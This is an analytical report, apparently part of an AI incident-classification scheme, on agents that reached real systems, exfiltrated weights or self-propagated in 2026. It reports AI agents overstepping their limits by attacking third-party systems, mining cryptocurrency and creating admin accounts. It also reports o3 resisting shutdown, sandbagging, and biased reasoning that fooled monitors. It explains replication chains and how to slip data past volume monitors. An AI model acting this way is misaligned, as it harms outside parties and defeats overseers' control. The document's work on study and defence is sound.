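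Both forms are open to the public, so the models did not bypass any barrier. But the owners opened the forms for specific purposes, and a police tip form is not meant for invented tips. Both cases are therefore external resource use in which the models exceeded the access they were granted. The White House task force that oversees AI called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". This is compatible with the State Department official's statement that its systems were never hacked, because a system can be used fraudulently without being hacked.

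Some of the other actions in Anthropic's report lacked only the operator's permission. For example, models used free link shorteners to get around length limits in their own tools. The companies that run these services offer them to everyone, so they had no grounds to object. Other models exploited basic software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data that the owner sold, clearly without the owner's permission. A coder should therefore record whose permission was missing, so that the class does not mix trivial evasions of a tool's limits with intrusions. Stan quotes Anthropic's view that the cases so far "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic has nevertheless turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

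### Mining on the developer's own machines

Alibaba's ROME model did something that sounds like simple theft of computing power. *Let It Flow*, the paper that introduces ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and the team found that their times matched episodes in the training logs when ROME was using tools and running code.

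*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. In another instance, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also tried to probe the internal network. No prompt requested these actions, and no task required them. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and calls it an "instrumental side effect" of letting the model use tools during such training. The logs support the claim that the agent made the connections, but they are weaker evidence for why it did so, since mining brought the agent no obvious benefit in its tasks.

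The processors were already part of the team's own training capacity, so under the scheme's definition the agent used no external resources when it diverted them. The diversion is a breach of task scope. The connection to the outside address does count as external resource use, because the operator had not allowed it. It is unclear whether the agent defeated a barrier to make the connection. The paper's phrase "assumed execution boundary" would fit a restriction that nobody had enforced, so the coder should record how the agent got out as undetermined until somebody establishes it.

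This class exists to identify outsiders who need to hear about an incident, so the owner of stolen computing power matters even if the theft costs the same whoever owns it. Renting processors from another firm would not change how an incident is coded, as long as the developer had paid for the capacity and the agent stayed within it. The developer would then be the only victim, and would already know about the incident.

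| Case | What the agent used | Agent's way out | Access at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, internal research model, early Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems, data and credentials | Path left open | Taken, except where a service required no login |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | A public software registry; a security firm's credentials and database; money (attempted) | Path left open | Registry: granted but exceeded. Database: taken |
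| AISI's agents | GitHub accounts; the trust of maintainers and others | Access granted | Granted but exceeded |
| Visa applications | A government form | Access granted, as far as is known | Granted but exceeded |
| Police tip | A police form | Access granted | Granted but exceeded |
| ROME | A connection to an outside address; the developer's own processors | Not established | Not established |

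### Operational failure or alignment failure

An operational failure is a mistake by the people who set up or run a system. An alignment failure is behavior by the model that its developer tried to train out of it. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it conceded that the line between them is not sharp. Its models had received false information, and a realistic target proves little in such an exercise. The company also thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

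Outsiders largely agreed. McKerchar had described OpenAI's July incident as more about containment than about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* cites security experts who blamed human error in basic security practice for the OpenAI incident as well. In the OECD's public incident monitor, where a language model labels events, the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributes the breach to misconfiguration.

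In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said. It now identified two alignment problems. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before.

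The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system, but the original had clearly acknowledged such a sign in only about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so.

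The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the registry was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated registry instead. If a false belief that the registry was not real had been driving the attack, the added signs should have made the attack less likely, but for the most part they did not.

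Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When the researchers paused its run and asked, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the target was a real company and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation itself. When asked who had given the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none. Proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour in reruns. A notice forbidding access cut how often it kept engaging with the site from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading.

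Anthropic describes weaknesses in these experiments. The researchers edited transcripts that already contained harmful actions, so a model may just have been continuing the pattern, and other language models graded most of the answers. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own account. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and a wider set of transcripts.

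Some news outlets kept the operational explanation after the September assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reported that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". That is correct but incomplete. The path was open, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but this explains only how the models could reach their victims. In Bouke's equation, the models' conduct made attempts more likely and the wrong setting made those attempts more likely to take effect, so a laboratory can reduce the risk by correcting either one.

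The rate of attempts appears to vary between models even when the operator's mistake is the same. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of its faulty exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

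Instructions also affect that rate, which makes the two kinds of failure harder to separate. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone every system not named in its task. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three turns had passed. Leaving out the rule is an operational mistake, whereas a model that stops following it after three turns has an alignment problem. AISI's case also involved both kinds of failure. Its staff had misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe wrongly that the task had no legitimate solution, but this does not explain all the misbehaviour.

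### Whether a mistaken belief should change the code

An agent's belief about whether its target is real matters when its developer decides how to respond to an incident. A model that would have stopped if it had known the target was real needs accurate information, while one that carries on regardless needs retraining. It also seems unfair to put an agent that attacked what it believed was a simulation in the same class as one that knowingly attacked a company. On this view, the person classifying the incidents should record the first as an accident.

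However, only two of Anthropic's four models described their surroundings as a simulation. Opus 4.7 thought that its target was real but that the target had agreed to take part. The early Opus 4.6 never mentioned a simulation and treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. An exemption for agents that mistake reality for a simulation would cover Mythos 5, the case that worries Anthropic most, but not the model that had tried eight times to give up.

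It is also hard to establish what an agent believed. Shortly after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. AISI also cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

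Exempting incidents in which the model believed its environment was simulated would most benefit the models that are best at persuading themselves of this. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. A coder who relied on that reasoning to classify the incident would make the same mistake, even though the model had entered the security firm's database.

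Biosafety rules already cover people who do not know what they are handling. A hospital must report a release even if its technician learned only afterwards that a patient's sample contained a select agent. The technician's ignorance explains what happened and helps identify a remedy, but the exposure must still be recorded.

The technician is the one in danger, though, whereas an agent's mistake endangers someone else. The 2014 anthrax accident at CDC is a closer match. The senders mistakenly believed the bacteria were dead, which endangered the recipients, and CDC still called it a potential exposure. The senders had at least run a check. The internal research model had too, but it drew a conclusion that most of the evidence contradicted. Mythos 5 never tested its assumption systematically.

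Investigators should therefore record a mistaken belief in the field for presumed intent, without changing the incident's class. Beside it, they should record what the operator had told the agent about its environment and what contrary evidence the agent had received before it acted, because they can verify both from the prompt and the logs. For Mythos 5, these entries would be a false assurance that it was offline and a long list of real websites. The technician with the patient's sample may have had no contrary evidence.

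## Weight exfiltration

When a developer stops an agent, everything the agent was doing ends, except any work it had already scheduled elsewhere. But a copy of the agent's weights remains usable, and whoever holds it can start the model again a year later on machines the developer doesn't know about. The scheme therefore treats custody of the weights as a separate boundary.

A stolen copy also lacks much of the protection around the original. It runs without the developer's classifiers, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, examined what it would take to protect weights from a range of malicious actors, and warned that if models improved quickly, adequate security would need immediate investment.

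*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, questions whether such a copy amounts to an escape. It points out that an agent with coherent goals may consist of more than its weights, and may also need a shared memory, a context or a group of helper agents. Even if the weights were enough, the agent's goals might concern only the particular copy that holds them, so a second copy would do nothing for the first. This is a good reason to avoid the word "escape" for stolen weights. The proposed class still applies, because its test is where the file went, not whether the same agent went with it.

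### Degrees of compromise

Security staff who find an intruder near the weights need to know what the intruder did with them. There are four main possibilities.

| Degree | What happened | First response | Entry for weight exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Someone without permission was able to read the weights | Close the access and check the logs for outgoing data | No, or "suspected" while logs are missing or unread |
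| Modification | Someone changed the weights where they were stored | Withdraw the changed version and restore a verified one | No |
| Partial copying | Part of the weights left, but too little to run | Stop the transfer and establish what left | Attempted |
| Full copying | A usable copy left | Assume that further copies exist and warn those at risk | Achieved |

These degrees do not always occur in order, since a saboteur can change weights without copying them. Modification does not count as weight exfiltration because nothing leaves the developer's custody, but the form still records that an intruder crossed that boundary. Modification could hurt the model's users more than theft would, because they would keep trusting the altered model. The risk is greatest at a company that hosts downloadable models, such as Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company found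 no sign after the July intrusion that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

The form should have a separate field for who or what moved the weights. A person may steal them, a model may copy itself, or a person may direct an agent to copy them. An agent could also meet the test during routine work, for example if it was told to back up a project and copied a model to a storage account that the developer had not approved.

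*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also leaves intent out of the decision to escalate an incident. It cites the precedent of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The same reasoning supports a single class for theft and self-copying, although the follow-up differs. Theft by a person is a matter for the police and whoever manages staff access. If a model copied itself without orders, it needs retraining, and investigators have to look for copies that are already running.

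### Imitation without the weights

A competitor can also reproduce much of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, a company asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation by AI companies based in China. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the attraction is gaining restricted capabilities faster and at lower cost.

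Distillation falls outside the class because the original weights never move, though the commercial damage may resemble that of a theft. It produces a new model with different weights, which resembles the original mainly in the areas that the questions covered. The defences also differ. A developer counters distillation by detecting bulk questioning and closing accounts, and securing its storage would not help. If the class included imitation, any real loss of weights would be hard to find among those millions of interactions. Distillation by people is not a containment failure, since no agent has crossed a boundary. An agent that distilled another company's model without permission would be classed as using external resources.

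### How long a theft takes

Weights are large, so copying them over a network takes time. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *R* bits per second, the transfer time in seconds is

*t* = 8*S* / *R*

because each byte has eight bits. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 100 megabits per second carries 100 million bits each second, so the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

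| Speed of the link | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.02% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 23% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |

The last column uses OpenAI's new half-hour limit for ruling out a false alert. On the slower links, nearly all of the file would still be uncopied when the half-hour ended, but on the fastest, the copy would already be complete. If a thief could compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, copying it at 100 megabits per second would take about 83 minutes instead of 22 hours.

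Suppose staff cut the 100-megabit connection after 11 hours, when half the file has gone. The percentage transferred is a poor guide to what the thief can do, so a simple percentage threshold would be a poor way to decide whether the theft was achieved. A language model passes text through its layers in order, so half of them will not reproduce the original. But models often still work after losing a few layers, so a thief with 95 per cent of the file might have a weaker but usable model. A very small transfer can matter more than either of these if the thief already has an earlier version, because a file containing only the changes since then may be enough to reconstruct the new one.

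The scheme counts a partial copy of a model as attempted exfiltration if nobody can run it, and the coder records how much was taken and which parts. An encrypted copy also counts as attempted exfiltration as long as the thief has no key. The coder may have to change the entry months later, since the thief may still get the key or the missing parts.

Small transfers have to be added together, because a monitor that judges each one separately could miss a theft split into parts. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found, an agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive and uploaded it in five parts. The escalation framework of Gomez and colleagues handles such cases with a rule borrowed from the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The rule groups incidents that share a root cause within a set period and assesses them as one. OpenAI's new network controls include volumetric detection,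 which looks for unusual amounts of data. Slow transfers are the hardest for this control to notice, but they also give the developer the most time to find them by other means.

### Weights in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic wrote that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July. The statement does not cover the fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered later. It is also weak evidence of how the models would behave if they could reach their weights, because the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

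OpenAI's technical report contains no comparable statement. It mentions the weights of the model behind most of the attack only among the measures taken afterwards. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work of that model's family and locked down the weights, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had found later. It moved the affected versions into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting them under new keys. OpenAI had announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and its August summary describes the weights as quarantined.

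A careful company would take these steps whether or not an intruder had reached the weights, so they are not evidence of theft. However, agents had administrator control of part of the research cloud on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI does not say whether any of this gave them access to weights, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that compromise. An outside coder should therefore enter weight exfiltration as "undetermined" rather than "no", because the published record does not establish that none occurred.

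### Tests of self-exfiltration

Testers can study weight exfiltration safely with dummy files. They tell a model, or let it discover, that a file contains its weights, give it a route to another server and watch what it does. In a December 2024 test, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, let OpenAI's o1 find a memo saying that a new model would replace it. OpenAI reported that o1 tried to copy its supposed weights in 2 per cent of cases. Developers have replaced o1 several times since then, so the figure is out of date, but the test design is still useful.

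More recent evidence is mostly indirect. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions a rogue AI exfiltrating its weights as a hypothetical scenario, which would require a model able to manipulate people and hack systems. Its evaluations concentrate on behaviours like these, which contribute to several scenarios. They can show that a model has the necessary skills, but not whether it would use them to copy itself. Claude Mythos Preview's refusal to steal weights when Anthropic asked it to is more direct evidence about whether a model would. Refusing a plain request is reassuring about misuse by people, but much less so about how an agent would behave after spending hours on an impossible task and finding that it can access its weights.

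In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents have made the company less certain. The rating covers many kinds of behaviour, so it does not show how often a model would try to copy itself.

There is some evidence about whether models have a motive to copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research, another testing group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". The paper concludes from these experiments that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Such a model might have a reason to copy itself. But blocking a shutdown script is a different act from moving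 a terabyte past a developer's security, and far easier, so the 79 per cent is not a rate of self-exfiltration.

A low score on a test of hacking or copying no longer proves that a model lacks the ability. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so the result does not show that Astra would do so unprompted.

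### Known thefts

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's most advanced weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak dates from March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had given only to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network. A coder would record weight exfiltration as achieved by a person, with "access granted" as the way out, since the leak most likely began with someone who had received the files legitimately.

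The lack of newer cases is only weak evidence that weights are secure. A developer may never notice that someone has copied the weights. A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep quiet, and a developer that discovered the theft might also prefer not to disclose it.

### Reporting a loss before any harm

American laboratories must report a stolen select agent even if nobody falls ill. Gomez and colleagues want a similar rule for weights. Their framework sorts AI incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need no international response. Weight exfiltration automatically falls into the first group, together with AI assistance for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the loss of developer control. They took the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which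 a country must always notify the WHO of smallpox or a new human influenza, even if there is only one case. They criticise California's SB 53 for counting weight exfiltration as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

They justify reporting before harm by three conditions, which must hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely.
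- No single party can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm.

Stolen weights clearly meet the third condition. The developer can see the file leave but not what the thief does with it, and a hospital later attacked with the stolen model cannot tell where the attacker got it. If the duty to report begins only with harm, the developer holding the evidence may never learn that the duty has begun. Gomez and colleagues add that developers, who see most hazards first, also have the least incentive to report them. The first condition holds too, at least while the transfer is running, as the 22-hour example shows.

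The second condition is more doubtful. The loss of custody is irreversible, but the harm depends on the model. A stolen copy of an old model that is weaker than the free alternatives gives the thief almost nothing. Supporters of automatic reporting can answer that the developer is badly placed to judge this within hours, and that an unnecessary notice does little harm compared with a missed one. Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, including cyber-espionage, deepfakes and an exposed database, but none was a theft of weights, so the framework offers no practical evidence on this point.

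A stronger objection is that a duty to report all unauthorised access could produce many notices about events in which no weights were copied, and regulators would have trouble finding the one that mattered. Staff and automated jobs read weights constantly, because a model cannot run without them. Some of this access will break a rule when a permission has expired or a script runs under the wrong account. An intruder may also hold administrator rights over a system for an hour without opening the weights it contains. NIH's rules avoid excessive reporting at BSL-2 by requiring immediate notice only of overt exposures.

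The objection counts against a duty to report access, but hardly at all against a duty to report copying. In a comparable case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated this as only an alert, their middle category, because of what an attacker could have done. Unauthorised access to weights could go into the same category. For routine breaches of access rules, a regulator could require a report only when the rate rises abnormally, as Gomez and colleagues propose for continuous harms such as the psychological effects of chatbots.

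Ambiguous cases still need a default rule. One option is to require developers to notify an authority immediately whenever an intruder could have copied the weights and they cannot show from their logs that no copy left. This resembles the rule on potential exposures at BSL-3. It would also give developers a reason to keep complete logs, because those with good records would have fewer doubtful events to report. In the case of OpenAI's research cloud, if any of the 956 secrets gave access to stored weights, the company would have had to notify an authority in July or show that no copy had left.

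## Self-propagation

Self-propagation is the class for agents that run copies of themselves without authorisation. The class requires running the copy because a copied model does nothing until then. It is the only one of the four classes in which a single failure can multiply without another mistake by the operator.

### The replication chain

An agent has to complete five steps to propagate, and defenders can stop it at any of them.

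| Step | What the agent needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | A usable copy of the weights, or access to a model that runs elsewhere | Control over the weights; closing the account |
| Obtain a machine | A computer that it has rented or broken into | Payment checks, patches, strong logins |
| Start a copy | The harness and its instructions, running and connected to the model | Blocking unapproved software |
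| Keep it running | Computing power and a network connection | Monitoring and clean-up |
| Repeat | A copy that can do all of this without help | A cap on the number of agents |

The first step in self-propagation is obtaining the model's weights. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can do this without theft, because anyone can download them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, distinguishes capability (whether an agent can complete every step) from propensity (whether it would try). Most of the evidence concerns capability.

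If an agent completes the chain once and the new copy sits on a forgotten server without starting another, responders have one machine to find. A spreading population is harder to deal with, because the copies that responders miss can replace the ones they shut down. Both cases belong in this class if the copy could have started another, so the form should also record how many copies ran and how many generations they reached.

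What the copies depend on also matters. A copy with its own weights needs a machine powerful enough to run them, but nobody can switch its model off from outside. A copy that calls a model hosted elsewhere can be a small program on almost any machine, but it stops working if the host cuts it off. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) that combined the two designs. Copies on machines with graphics processors were meant to run the model and answer requests from copies on machines without them.

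### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of new infections that each case causes. For agents, it is the average number of working copies that each copy starts:

*R* = *n* × *p*

Here *n* is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime, and *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a working copy. The product *np* corresponds to *bp* in Takashita's model, except that *p* now covers the whole chain and not just a harness's approval.

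Suppose each copy makes 20 attempts and 4 per cent of them succeed. Then *R* is 0.8. The original starts 0.8 copies on average, those start 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*) = 1 / 0.2 = 5

If 4 per cent of attempts succeed, the result is a handful of copies, but at 6 per cent *R* is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. Each generation is then on average a fifth larger than the last, with about six copies in the tenth and 38 in the twentieth.

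Even when *R* is 1.2, about two-thirds of outbreaks would die out by chance. The original agent fails in all 20 of its attempts 29 per cent of the time, and its first few copies may fail too. Takashita simulated populations in which each agent made eight attempts. No population reached 100,000 agents when *R* was 0.9, but 21 per cent did when it was 1.1. One agent's failure to spread is therefore weak evidence that *R* is below 1.

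*R* also doesn't measure speed. In the Palisade experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so ten generations would take five to ten hours. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder.

### Where the calculation fails for software

The formula assumes that every copy makes the same number of attempts with the same chance of success, that one attempt does not affect another, and that targets never run out. Software can violate all of these assumptions.

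Patching changes *p* for every copy at once. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so its *R* falls to zero once owners have patched the flaws those attacks exploit. An agent can look for another way in. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that agents, because they could read published warnings, took control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended. Patching still lowers *p* for an agent-driven worm, but no single patch brings *p* to zero.

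Shared weak points make the average success rate misleading. Suppose one company network in ten runs the same faulty program, and an agent succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts there and in none elsewhere. The average success rate is 4 per cent, so 20 attempts give an *R* of 0.8. A regulator who saw only the average would expect every outbreak to fade, even though *R* is 8 inside an affected network.

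Copies can also help one another. In the Toronto design, copies shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that no two would attack the same machine. Their attempts were therefore not independent, and *p* could rise as the population grew.

Growth also slows as targets run out. A population with an *R* above 1 should grow faster and faster at first, but the Toronto study found roughly steady growth, which slowed as only the difficult machines in its small network remained. Early growth is a better guide to *R* than the number of copies divided by the number of agents. That figure is below 1 however fast the agents spread, because every agent except the original has exactly one parent. On average, the original and its 20.4 copies started 20.4 copies between them, or 0.95 each.

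Unlike pathogens, some AI agents can be shut down centrally. If every copy calls the same hosted model, the host can bring *p* to zero everywhere by closing the accounts. A population that runs its own open weights can't be stopped this way. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* argues that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop its worm, because the remaining copies could share out the work and reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned. This seems too strong, because copies on machines without graphics processors would have no model to use if defenders found and disabled every machine that ran it.

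Takashita also simulated a cap on the total number of agents. Without a cap, populations with an *R* of 2 reached 100,000 agents about 90 per cent of the time. They never did so under a cap of 4,096, since the cap itself rules that out. An operator can impose a cap only where it controls the start of every agent, so nobody can impose one on stolen machines.

### Laboratory evidence

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai made some of the early claims of self-replication. In one experiment, summarised by Air and colleagues, an open model with 32 billion weights copied itself in 70 per cent of runs. The researchers had given it access to the target machine, so the experiment tested whether the model could install and start itself, but not whether it could obtain a machine. In another experiment, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according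 to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such prompts make it hard to tell what the models would do unasked.

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, tests four steps in the chain: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them on other machines and staying there. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A 7 per cent chance per try meets that standard, so the score is not a value for *p*. RepliBench also doesn't test the whole chain in one run. If four steps each succeed independently half the time, an agent completes all four in about 6 per cent of attempts.

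AISI later reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations.

The Palisade study combined the steps in one task, in which agents had to break into a machine on an isolated network and set up a working copy of a model there. The prompt named the target, which had one simple planted weakness, no defences and enough computing power to run the model. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

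| Attacking model | Model it copied | Runs | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
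| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |

Opus 4.5 took control of the target in every run but rarely got the copy to work, so its main obstacle was installation. Opus 4.6 succeeded at both steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. The scheme should count such a case as self-propagation if the new agent receives the same harness and instructions and can repeat the process. Although the original agent has not strictly copied itself, the spread continues whichever model runs the agent. The form can record the change of model.

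Refusals also affect *R*. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 runs. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 15 per cent. However, users can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could repeat the attack. The larger Qwen model's success rate, excluding refusals, fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Each machine had a different weakness, so the rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and had set up each machine to find the next. They ended the run after the third copy.

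A success rate of 6 per cent would give an *R* of 1.2 if each copy could try 20 similar targets. But few servers on the public internet have the graphics processors to run the larger Qwen model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues did not test how hard it is to find machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable, but they think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

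Outside experts raised similar doubts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one says that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that even moderate monitoring could make the results far less alarming. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns in the same article that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that can copy itself to thousands of computers. The file-size objection is weaker for companies that work with AI, where large model transfers are routine.

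In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reported a larger test of self-propagation. Researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released a worm from one machine into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 others. They did this 15 times, each for a week without human help. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, in two of the 15 runs.

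Every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences, so the worm never had to search for a vulnerable machine among well-protected ones. Even so, only 44 per cent of individual break-in attempts succeeded, and the worm spread because its copies kept retrying the difficult machines. Once an agent had broken in, it started a copy 88 per cent of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had built.

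To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors that every copy called, instead of transferring it with each copy. They tested the transfer of the model separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). The main runs therefore measure how a program spreads when it calls a model hosted elsewhere, and they may overstate how fast a worm would spread if it had to find its own processors.

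Later work suggests that cheap devices could supply that computing power. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October report in which Anthropic's researchers explained how a program split itself among 15 Android television boxes, using a little of each one's processing power. A coder should count that as one copy on 15 machines, since no box holds a complete agent. Removing a few boxes might disable the whole copy, unless the program keeps spares.

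Developers relaxed their rules on replication as capability rose. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

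### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent spreading copies of itself outside a laboratory. In the Palisade and Toronto experiments, the researchers intended the copies to spread and kept them inside their test networks, so these were not containment failures.

According to Mousicos, Anthropic called AI worms "months away" in October. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary worms have spread without human help for decades, and WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. An agent can also change its method when an attack fails.

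The absence of known cases is more reassuring for hosted models than for open ones, because a developer can see unusual use of a model on its own servers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that open weights make incidents harder for developers to observe, and they consider the Toronto result more worrying than the summer's sandbox escapes. The owner of an infected machine might find the intrusion but record it as ordinary malware, especially if the agent's harness looks like any other program.

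### Notes and keys left for later runs

The closest case to self-propagation in 2026 is the message board on OpenAI's package service, where agents under test left information, accounts and credentials that later runs picked up.

Wijk and colleagues describe one such handover. About ten hours after an agent set up the main board, a newcomer with the same task found it, and the founder gave the newcomer a dossier of its research. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents joined in.

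Material left behind could be useful even to a different model. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents based on another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

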